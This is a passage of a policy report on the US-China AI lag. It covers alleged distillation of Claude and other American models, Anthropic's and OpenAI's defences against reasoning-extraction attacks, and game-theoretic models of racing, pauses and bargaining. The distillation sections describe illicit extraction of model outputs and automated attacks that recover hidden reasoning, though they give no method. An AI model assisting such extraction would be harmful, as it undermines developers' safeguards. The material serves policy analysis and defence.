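Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make the accusations more credible, but SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies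 and supports export controls on chips.

Other American developers reported similar activity. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, but CNAS (2026), another American think tank, notes that Google didn't name those responsible.

The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the US government's fullest accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. It named the four companies in the table, plus StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claimed that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. They wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. They also thought the Chinese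 government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

China rejects these accusations. Its embassy called an earlier White House claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Unwire's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026), a Hong Kong article, reports that in July the Commerce Ministry said that American charges lacked a factual or legal basis, that Chinese companies had long invested in basic research, and that American companies distil Chinese models too. After the September advisory, Beijing added that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

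Many companies use distillation, but that doesn't rebut the charge of unauthorised access. The charge is still disputed, however. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in The Korea Times, described the accusations in September as "still contested allegations". The public can read the agencies' and companies' conclusions, but not the account records behind them.

In September, Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending some of their own users' requests to Claude. If so, a tester who used one of their online services might sometimes have measured Claude instead of the Chinese model. There is no evidence that this happened with benchmark questions. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running the downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

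### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese companies' rapid advances depend to a significant extent on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no percentage or estimate in months. The White House was more cautious about the results in its April memo, conceding that distilled models may not fully match the originals, though they can look competitive on selected benchmarks at lower cost (New Kerala, 2026).

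The number of exchanges suggests that distillation could matter more in post-training than in pretraining. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the 28.8 million attributed to Alibaba would total about 58 billion tokens. That is only 0.4 per cent of the data DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, too little to replace pretraining. But a campaign of this size could supply a very large share of the post-training data, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for one stage of R1's post-training.

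But more exchanges don't reliably produce a better model. Anthropic attributed nearly 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet MiniMax didn't have the best Chinese model in any of the comparisons in earlier sections. The counts cover different periods and include only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected, so DeepSeek may have collected more elsewhere.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Fable. Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Fable 5 became public. It must have started pretraining such a large model well before Fable 5's release, so Fable could have affected only the later stages of training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved its Fable or Mythos models, but the summary of cases in its introduction doesn't identify the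 company responsible.

K3's poor hacking results might be a result of distillation. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, coding and agentic work. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so the training data would have included few answers to them. But K3 was also far behind on FrontierMath, and Claude doesn't refuse mathematics problems. A lack of training in both fields would explain both results.

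GLM-5.3 also complicates this explanation. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 by extracting hacking abilities from leading American models. If Z.ai did this, the safeguards didn't stop it from obtaining those skills. One possible route, according to OpenAI, is that a student model trained on harmless coding answers may learn skills that also work for hacking.

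Lambert argued in August that distillation wasn't the main cause of GLM-5.3's progress. Z.ai kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and greatly extended its post-training, with more varied tasks, more computation and more environments, which are practice settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Lambert argued that a company can't simply distil environments, the systems that run thousands of them, or the methods for combining them.

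Lambert also credits Z.ai's skilled researchers and its ties to Tsinghua University. GLM-5.3 handles only text, so Z.ai could concentrate on fewer abilities than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Chinese companies may also be buying from American data suppliers many of the same practice environments that American companies use. This would explain some of the similarity between the two countries' models, though he is very unsure how large this trade is.

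Anthropic reported that distillers had used Claude to create tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had used it to grade answers. This is relevant to Lambert's argument about environments because it means a teacher model can supply part of an environment, though not the computers or training methods. Anthropic also said in October that Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. This weakens Lambert's best example, but evidence of an attempt doesn't show how much Z.ai gained from it.

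Scaling01 found that Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could training towards well-known tests, luck, or the ordinary advantage of repeating what others have already worked out. Most likely, distillation saved Chinese developers a good deal of work in post-training, while their own skill and the American release delays also kept the gap small. The public evidence isn't good enough to estimate more precisely how much each factor contributed.

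### Why a steady lag can hide dependence

Two followers can stay equally far behind a leader for years and still have very different prospects if only one of them depends on learning from the leader. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader gains 14 points a year on some capability scale and each follower is 5 points behind. The independent follower gains 14 points a year by its own efforts. The dependent one gains 9 that way, plus one point a year for every point it is behind, because a larger gap leaves more to learn from the leader. With a 5-point gap, it also gains 14 points a year.

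| | Independent follower | Dependent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Gap while it can use the leader's outputs | 5 points | 5 points |
| Gap one year after losing them | 5 points | 10 points |
| Time to catch up if the leader stops improving | 4.3 months | 5.3 months |
| Rate of progress once level | 14 points a year | 9 points a year |

Before the cut-off, both followers have a backward-looking lag of 4.3 months, and no one could tell them apart by their benchmark scores. A year after the cut-off, the dependent follower's lag has doubled to 8.6 months. It can catch up if the leader stops improving, but otherwise it can't stay level, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

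80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies a similar argument to China and concludes that the country couldn't keep up without American help. That goes further than the evidence on distillation allows. A follower's rate of progress can also change. A commentator on X, quoted by Unwire, thinks some Chinese teams spent so much time and money on distillation that they neglected other research. Losing access might slow such teams at first and then push them to do that research.

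### The autumn defences and DeepSeek's estimate

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new measures had reduced the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic uses software to detect and block attempts to extract reasoning, limits the movement of reasoning between accounts, and bans or restricts repeat offenders. It had already stopped many new accounts from editing the conversation around encrypted reasoning. In November it extended that restriction to all software developers using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

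A distiller who used to collect 10 million useful pieces of reasoning would still get 1 million after a 90 per cent reduction, but only 100,000 after a 99 per cent reduction. One million might be plenty for post-training. Anthropic's figures also can't include distillation that it failed to detect, and anyone with access to Claude can still collect its final answers.

OpenAI reported an even larger fall in a controlled test. Automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier request. They succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for attacks on the current request's reasoning also fell, from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. OpenAI ran these attacks itself, and a determined competitor may find others.

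Accounts from China suggest that the defences are having some effect. Unwire cites a researcher at a large Chinese technology company who says that getting training data may now take ten attempts where it once took one. Someone in the AI data business told the same Chinese outlet that the defences could matter more than the chip restrictions. That opinion needs some caution, because people who supply training data may gain from a shortage of distilled data.

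The most specific estimate is an internal one from DeepSeek. SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"* (2026), a Korean summary of an investigation by The Information, attributes it to one source. According to the estimate, DeepSeek's gap to the best American models, now three to six months, could grow to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware appears to come from this estimate.

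Taken at face value, the estimate means that distillation narrows DeepSeek's gap with American models by three to six months. DeepSeek's researchers should know better than outsiders how much they rely on those models. But a single anonymous source described the estimate, and the summary doesn't explain how DeepSeek calculated it or how long the gap would take to grow. The estimate also assumes that distillation is blocked completely, while Chinese companies keep teams that look for new methods. One employee described asking an American model to criticise and correct their own model's answers. Hiding the American model's reasoning doesn't stop this method, because it uses the model's judgments.

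Benchmark results from November can't show how much the defences matter. Developers had probably collected much of the training data for that month's Chinese models before October, and the US rule on rented chips had only just taken effect. Models trained later may help separate the effects of the chip shortage from those of losing distillation. A chip shortage should slow progress across most fields and make very large models especially difficult to train. Losing distillation should slow progress most in coding, agentic work and tool use, where Anthropic says most of the extraction took place.

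## How the size of the gap could affect willingness to bargain

No one will know for some months whether the chip rule and the defences against distillation have widened the gap. Governments may have to decide sooner whether to negotiate limits on AI, such as a pause in training more powerful models, a cap on computing power or compulsory safety tests. The size of the gap could affect that decision in several ways, some making governments more willing to negotiate and others less.

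In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why countries ever fight, since both sides could avoid the losses from fighting by agreeing on the outcome beforehand. Suppose two countries dispute $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each country $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each country on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

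If one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth $60 to it and nothing to the other. Both countries then prefer any split that gives the stronger one between $60 and $100. In general, suppose country A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting, as shares of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither country likes or dislikes risk, both prefer any deal in which A's share is between

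*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

The width of this range does not depend on *p*, except near the extremes. Relative strength changes the terms of the deal, but there is always some deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

With AI, the usual alternative to a deal is an unrestricted race, which is expensive and risks a serious accident. If the analogy holds, a gap of any size can rule out agreement only through its effect on something else, such as the danger of the race, the temptation to cheat or what each side expects to happen next.

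### A small gap

The argument that a small gap favours agreement has three premises:

1. Each side has a substantial chance of losing the race.
2. Each would rather have a moderate outcome for certain than gamble on winning or losing everything.
3. Each can rely on the other to keep to the limits.

The second premise matters because, as Fearon notes, dislike of risk widens the range of acceptable deals, and the gamble is riskiest when the chances are even. Two nearly equal sides may also agree on terms more easily, since the same limit for both will seem fair.

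The third premise is the weakest, because a close race rewards whoever cuts corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main variables:

- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* is the importance of capability. When it is high, a team gains little by taking risks.
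- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster.

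When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the leader's capability minus the second team's. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety level is

*s* = Δ / *e*

or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/*e*, and it rises as the gap shrinks.

For example, if enmity is 0.8 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. A higher safety level would give the second team a reason to overtake the leader. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. That would be worth about 0.3 to the second team, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it let the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.25, the second team could win only by going below 0.05, which is worth no more than letting the leader win (0.25 ×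 0.2 = 0.05).

This model has no agreements in it, but we can add one. Suppose two teams promise each other complete safety. If both keep the promise, the leader wins and the second team gets 0.2. If the second team secretly lowers its safety to just under 1 − Δ, it wins instead and gets almost 1 − Δ. With enmity at 0.8, the results are:

| Gap (Δ) | Risk of disaster without a deal | Second team's gain from a deal that both keep | Its further gain from secretly cheating |
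|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A smaller gap makes the deal more valuable and cheating more tempting. An agreement between near-equals would therefore depend more on inspection, but the objection doesn't show that they have less reason to negotiate.

Whether a gap counts as small depends on how much time a team can save by skipping safety work. If complete safety took a month, roughly scaling01's allowance for the extra American safety testing, a follower five months behind couldn't catch up by skipping all of it, so the leader could be as careful as it liked. If complete safety took a year, a five-month gap would be 5/12, or about 0.42, in the model's units. With enmity at 0.8, the leader would then choose a safety level of only 0.52. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how long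 it would take to make a very powerful AI safe, or whether the risk falls steadily with the time spent.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their version, a country whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability

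1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6 and 98 per cent if it is 20. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a country little, so even close rivals have reason to be careful. A small gap is dangerous mainly when small leads usually decide the winner.

### A large lead

A leader that is far ahead can use some of its lead to take precautions and still finish first. In the model with known capabilities, a gap of at least *e* is enough for the leader to choose complete safety. In practice, the leader has to fear an accident enough to slow down and believe that the follower won't catch up in the meantime.

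This is an argument for restraint, which the leader can exercise alone. The leader may still not want an agreement, because if it expects to win anyway, a treaty mainly limits its freedom. It may not want to slow down either. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes the view that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He rejects this view but thinks it is influential in policymaking. A government that holds it won't slow down for safety, however large its lead is.

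The follower may also refuse a deal. In the $100 example, the weaker country accepts a poor split because fighting would be worse. But limits on AI also affect how strong each country will be in later negotiations. Fearon discusses a similar problem with territory. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. China might have the same concern about a freeze on computing power, since a freeze at present levels would leave the United States with about seven times as much as China.

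Countries sometimes accept an inferior position. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with peaceful nuclear technology. Even Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build a bomb, decided not to race. But China is much closer to the United States in AI than those countries were to the nuclear powers, so it has less reason to stop competing.

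*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a similar exchange, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping to it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither very small nor very large. The United States has mostly withheld technology rather than shared it, mainly through export controls and defences against distillation.

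A large lead may not make the race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk if enmity is low but raises it if enmity is high. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the risk falls as the gap grows at any level of enmity. Whether a large lead encourages caution therefore depends on which model is closer to reality and on how hostile the two countries are.

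A country's lead is also hard to use for safety because it doesn't belong to any one company. On Epoch AI's index in September 2026, Anthropic's best model was only 1.4 points ahead of OpenAI's, or a little over a month of progress at the American rate. Anthropic could have been five months ahead of every Chinese company and still have felt unable to slow down. The US government would have to slow all the leading American companies together, or the companies would have to agree among themselves to slow down.

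### A six-month pause

If the leader is considering stopping development for six months to work on safety, its officials need to know how long the follower will take to reach the level at which they stop. A backward-looking lag measures something else, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. If officials read that the follower is five months behind, and that figure is a backward-looking lag, they can't conclude from it that the follower would catch up a month before the pause ended.

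If the leader is six points ahead on some capability scale and has been gaining 1.2 points a month, the backward-looking lag is 6 / 1.2 = 5 months. If the follower gains two-thirds of a point a month, its forward-looking lag is 6 / (2/3) = 9 months. The table shows what happens if the leader stops and the follower carries on at the same rate.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap in points | Forward-looking lag | Backward-looking lag |
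|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 6 months | 6.3 months |
| 6 | 2 | 3 months | 7.7 months |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 months |

After six months the leader is still two points ahead. The follower has been catching up, but the backward-looking lag has grown from 5 months to 7.7 because the leader's best model keeps getting older. Until the follower caught up completely, an official who watched only this lag would think the pause was increasing the lead.

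A negotiator therefore needs the forward-looking lag, counted from the first day of the pause. This lag depends on which trend is used. According to scaling01's trend lines, on the day Kimi K3 was released, Moonshot's trend was 5.3 months from the level of Claude Mythos Preview, and the trend for China as a whole was 7.7 months from it. A six-month pause beginning that day would have ended the US lead on Moonshot's trend, but not on the trend for China as a whole.

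A government would also need to consider the uncertainty around the central estimate. The 90 per cent range for Moonshot's trend line, counted from K3's release, runs from about 3.8 to 7.3 months. A cautious government would plan around the low end, and might consider three months safe but not six. It would also have to consider whether the follower's rate of progress would change. A follower that learns from the leader's models might slow down as it caught up and had less to copy, or it might spend more and speed up if it saw a chance to take the lead. If the American companies had better models that they hadn't released, the true forward-looking lag would be longer.

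In a joint pause, the size of the lag matters less than whether both sides really stop. If both stop completely for six months, the gap is still six points at the end and the follower still needs nine months to close it. The backward-looking lag rises from five months to 11, but only because six months have passed.

Cheating on a pause would help the leader more than the follower. If the follower trained in secret for two months before anyone noticed, it would gain about 1.3 points and still be well behind. The leader would gain 2.4 points in the same time, which would take the follower another 3.6 months to make up. The follower may therefore need quick and reliable inspection even more than the leader does. Both would also have to agree on what a pause covers. If training stopped but companies could still install more chips or test new methods on small models, the two countries might progress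 at different speeds once training resumed.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a joint pause would last. They argue that armed forces want the dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, that a pause is meant to prevent. Without a way to verify the agreement, each side would keep working for fear that the other was doing so in secret. A leader that pauses alone needs no inspectors and can start again whenever it likes, but it gets no restraint from the other side in return.

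### A changing gap

The examples so far have mostly treated the two countries' relative strength as fixed, but Fearon shows why a change in relative strength can prevent agreement even when both sides know exactly what is happening. Suppose the rising country's chance of winning a fight is 30 per cent today and will be 60 per cent next year. If the prize is worth $100 and fighting would cost each side $20, the rising country can expect between $10 and $50 of it today, and between $40 and $80 next year.

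A deal that gives the rising country $30 is acceptable to both countries now, but next year the rising country will want to reopen it. It might sincerely promise not to, but no court can enforce that promise. It may also prefer to wait for better terms. The declining country may then prefer to fight while it is still strong. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. He thinks fear of Russia's growing strength made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though he doubts that this alone caused the war.

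In his model of repeated bargaining, the rising side's chance of winning goes from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> after one period. The declining side attacks in the first period if

*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − *δ*)<sup>2</sup>

where *c* is the declining side's cost of fighting and *δ* is how much a country values the next period compared with this one. If *δ* is 0.9 and *c* is 2, an increase from 50 to 55 per cent leaves the left side below zero, so there is no attack. An increase to 65 per cent gives 0.085 on the left and 0.02 on the right, so the declining side attacks.

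The strongest objection to this argument comes from the same model. The countries can avoid war when the balance of power shifts only slightly, because the rising side can compensate the declining one in advance by giving it everything at stake in the first period. In AI, a country that was catching up might accept strict inspections or tight limits now in exchange for looser ones later. The declining side also has a good reason to settle before its position gets worse. Fearon finds that strategic concessions lead to war only when the countries can't divide them into small enough steps to keep adjusting the balance between them. A series of short pauses, each depending on the last, might therefore work better than one long commitment.

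Waiting is also risky, because the declining side could use sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think any country that seems about to gain dominance through AI should expect rivals to disrupt its projects, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat of sabotage gives a country pulling ahead a reason to offer terms. But it could also lead to the kind of preventive attack that Fearon describes, particularly if the two sides disagreed about when a project had become threatening.

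A further problem is that the US and China could each reasonably expect to gain by waiting. Projections from the two main indices disagree about whether Chinese models will ever catch up. American officials could also expect the chip rule and the distillation defences to widen the gap, while Chinese officials could expect domestic chips to narrow it. If each side expects better terms next year, both will wait. A steady gap of nine months might therefore be easier to bargain over than a gap of four months that each side expects to move in its favour.

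### Uncertainty about the gap

Two countries can also fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who is stronger. In the $100 example, if each is certain that it would win, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Milder overconfidence may still leave room for a deal. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each wants at least $40, which leaves $20 to bargain over. That room disappears only when their estimates of their own chances add up to 140 per cent or more. If fighting cost more, they could be more overconfident and still agree. Similarly, if both governments thought an AI race was very dangerous, they could disagree considerably about who was ahead and still prefer a deal.

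The argument holds only if the countries are overconfident, not just uncertain. If each country thought it had only a 40 per cent chance of winning, each would accept anything above $20, and a deal would be easier to reach than if both knew their true odds. So exaggerated fear of a rival could help negotiations, though it could also make a country race harder.

According to Fearon, two rational governments may not simply compare what they know because each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Proving its strength can also require a government to reveal information that helps its rival. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Japan's army was stronger than most Russians believed. But Russia had no reason to trust Japan's claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it harder for Japan to win. Similarly, an AI company that wanted to prove it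 had a much stronger unreleased model would have to let outsiders test the model, which could reveal something about how it worked.

Public benchmarks should reduce this problem because both governments can see the same scores. However, estimates of the gap range from "3 per cent" to nine months, and each government can choose the one it prefers. Governments may also read the same uncertain evidence differently. According to the newsletter article *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

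Fearon himself thinks that private information about military strength may matter less than leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated situation. If such information were often important, a rival's tough stand in a crisis would make leaders lower their estimate of their own chances of winning, and he knows of no clear case of this. Better benchmarks would help less if the main problem is how leaders interpret them. *War Is in the Error Term* makes the more basic objection that Fearon's conditions are necessary for conflict but not sufficient. Many countries misjudge each other without fighting, and whether a misjudgement leads to war is partly chance.

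The more surprising objection is that better information can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
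|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't realistic for governments that can read benchmark results, so the last two columns are the more useful comparison. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, and a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. When both teams know each other's capability as well, strong teams also cut corners if they are close in capability. With high enmity, this makes full information more dangerous unless capability hardly matters. With low enmity, full information can be safer, as in the last row.

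Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this result holds in a narrower range of cases. In their main example, where *µ* is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, full information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. Discovering a wide gap lets both sides compete less, and below that level this benefit outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow gap.

Two events in October 1957 suggest that accurate information about a rival's capabilities can either slow a race or speed it up. That month, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. Also in October 1957, the Soviet Union launched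 Sputnik, the first satellite, showing publicly that it was slightly ahead. The United States revived its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite within four months. Both cases fit the theory, but they don't test it very well, since rivalry between the two countries could have produced the same responses without any change in information.

The two kinds of model are compatible because Fearon's covers whether countries reach an agreement, while the race models cover how careful countries are if they don't. Publishing an accurate measurement of a small US-China gap could make a deal easier, but could also make the race more dangerous if negotiations failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements for future research, and suggest that information may have different effects when countries can respond to each other's behaviour over time. The case for publishing better measurements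 is therefore strongest when governments are also willing to negotiate.

### Is a lead of a few months decisive?

All of these arguments hold only if being ahead matters a great deal. If a five-month lead gives no lasting advantage, the leader risks little by pausing and the follower risks little by staying behind.

One way to judge a lead is by the length of the tasks that models can do. Scaling01 uses a doubling time of about four months for software tasks. At that rate, models five months ahead can do tasks about 2.4 times as long, and models nine months ahead can do tasks nearly five times as long. If the follower's models could do tasks that take a person ten hours, models five months ahead could do tasks that take about 24. A lead of that size would be commercially valuable, but it probably wouldn't let one country dominate another.

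Military dominance would take more. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might produce a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's infrastructure, or a way to find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry its nuclear weapons. The leader would have to invent such a capability, build it and use it before the follower caught up or found a defence. A few months might be enough if it needed only software, but seems far too short if it needed new sensors, satellites or missiles.

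The best argument that a lead of months could be decisive is that AI may take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. They use the term "intelligence recursion" for AIs designing their successors without human help. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think the first country to achieve this might stay ahead for years or indefinitely.

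Suppose recursive self-improvement speeds up progress tenfold, and the leader begins it five months before the follower. In those five months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 50 months at the old rate. When the follower begins, it is still five months behind on the calendar, but the capability gap is ten times as large, equal to more than four years of progress at the old rate.

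This result depends on several assumptions, and the most important is that progress doesn't level off. If the faster research ran out of improvements after the equivalent of two years' progress, the leader would reach the limit in 2.4 months and the follower in month 7.4, so the leader's large advantage would last only a few months. The speed-up might also be less than tenfold, because researchers need chips to run experiments, and 10,000 extra AI researchers would not add any chips. The follower could also steal or copy the leader's discoveries. Sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect, could stop the leader before it finished.

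Abiri thinks leads in AI are short-lived because capabilities spread so quickly. His main figures show the US-China gap falling from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months, but they come from the Arena ratings, where percentages mean little. The lag in months is better evidence for his view. On Epoch AI's index, a Chinese model matched GPT-5 after eight months. But this shows only how quickly followers have caught up with earlier models. A leader could still use a temporary advantage to do something the follower couldn't undo.

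The measurements show no clear sign that AI-assisted research is lengthening the American lead. The average lag was seven months from 2023 to 2025, and Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out. The clearest hint of a change is in scaling01's trend for Anthropic, which rises by 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI, 16.2 for Z.ai and 13.8 for Moonshot. Without Claude Mythos Preview, whose score is an estimate, Anthropic's figure falls to 18.1. This is only weak evidence against Hendrycks and colleagues, because they are describing fully automated research. A lead could stay at five months for years and then start to matter very quickly once a company had fully automated its research.

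Governments will act on what they believe a lead is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium it would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was possible, and the United States put far more money into building it and relatively less into safety. A government that became equally sure about AI might take similar risks to keep a five-month lead, even if the lead turned out to be worth very little.

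## How Washington and Beijing have used the estimates

In early summer 2026, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, changed his estimate of the gap within a few weeks. He had put the American lead at six to nine months, but after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, he called it "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to The Next Web's *A cheap Chinese AI model is closing in on Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He ranked it just below Claude Opus 4.8 and about level with GPT-5.5.

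Sacks's first estimate was probably closer for general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 6.7 points less than GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, which is nearly six months of progress at the American rate, and CAISI found it comparable to a model six months older. Sacks had some evidence for the second estimate, too. GLM-5.2 came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index and almost tied with GPT-5.5 on that company's test of professional work. The words "currently available" may also matter, because Washington had ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign users, so customers in much of the world couldn't get the strongest American models.

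### What Americans concluded

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, NDTV reports. His argument depends on how long the regulation would delay development.

Others in Washington were asking how to compete. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. That fits K3's results on Artificial Analysis's index but not on Epoch AI's, which put it several months behind. Chow lists three questions that the new models had raised:

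- how tightly to control access to the best American models
- whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models inside the United States
- how to persuade other countries to adopt American AI

Negotiating with China isn't on the list. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on".

Like Sacks, President Trump opposed slowing down, but he wanted to keep a lead that Sacks thought had nearly gone. When he met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A day after the visit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up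 AI safety channel* (2026). In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

Trump also assumed a US lead in his comments on chips. He suggested to Fox News that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. Under that approach, China would get better chips over time, but they would always be older than the ones American companies had.

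Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said on 20 November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). UK AISI measures the lag in hacking for a similar reason, since a lead can give defenders time to prepare.

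Bessent thought China's chips were "probably many years behind" and cited the country's few orders for Nvidia's H200 as a sign that it was trying to build its own chips. He and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differed over export controls. Earlier in November, Bessent had said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of some Nvidia chips. After the Shenzhen summit, he played down the disagreement.

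Some AI executives urged caution. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The smaller China's forward-looking lag, the more such a plan depends on global cooperation. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning that people could lose control of AI far more capable than themselves. In response, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

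### What Chinese officials, experts and companies said

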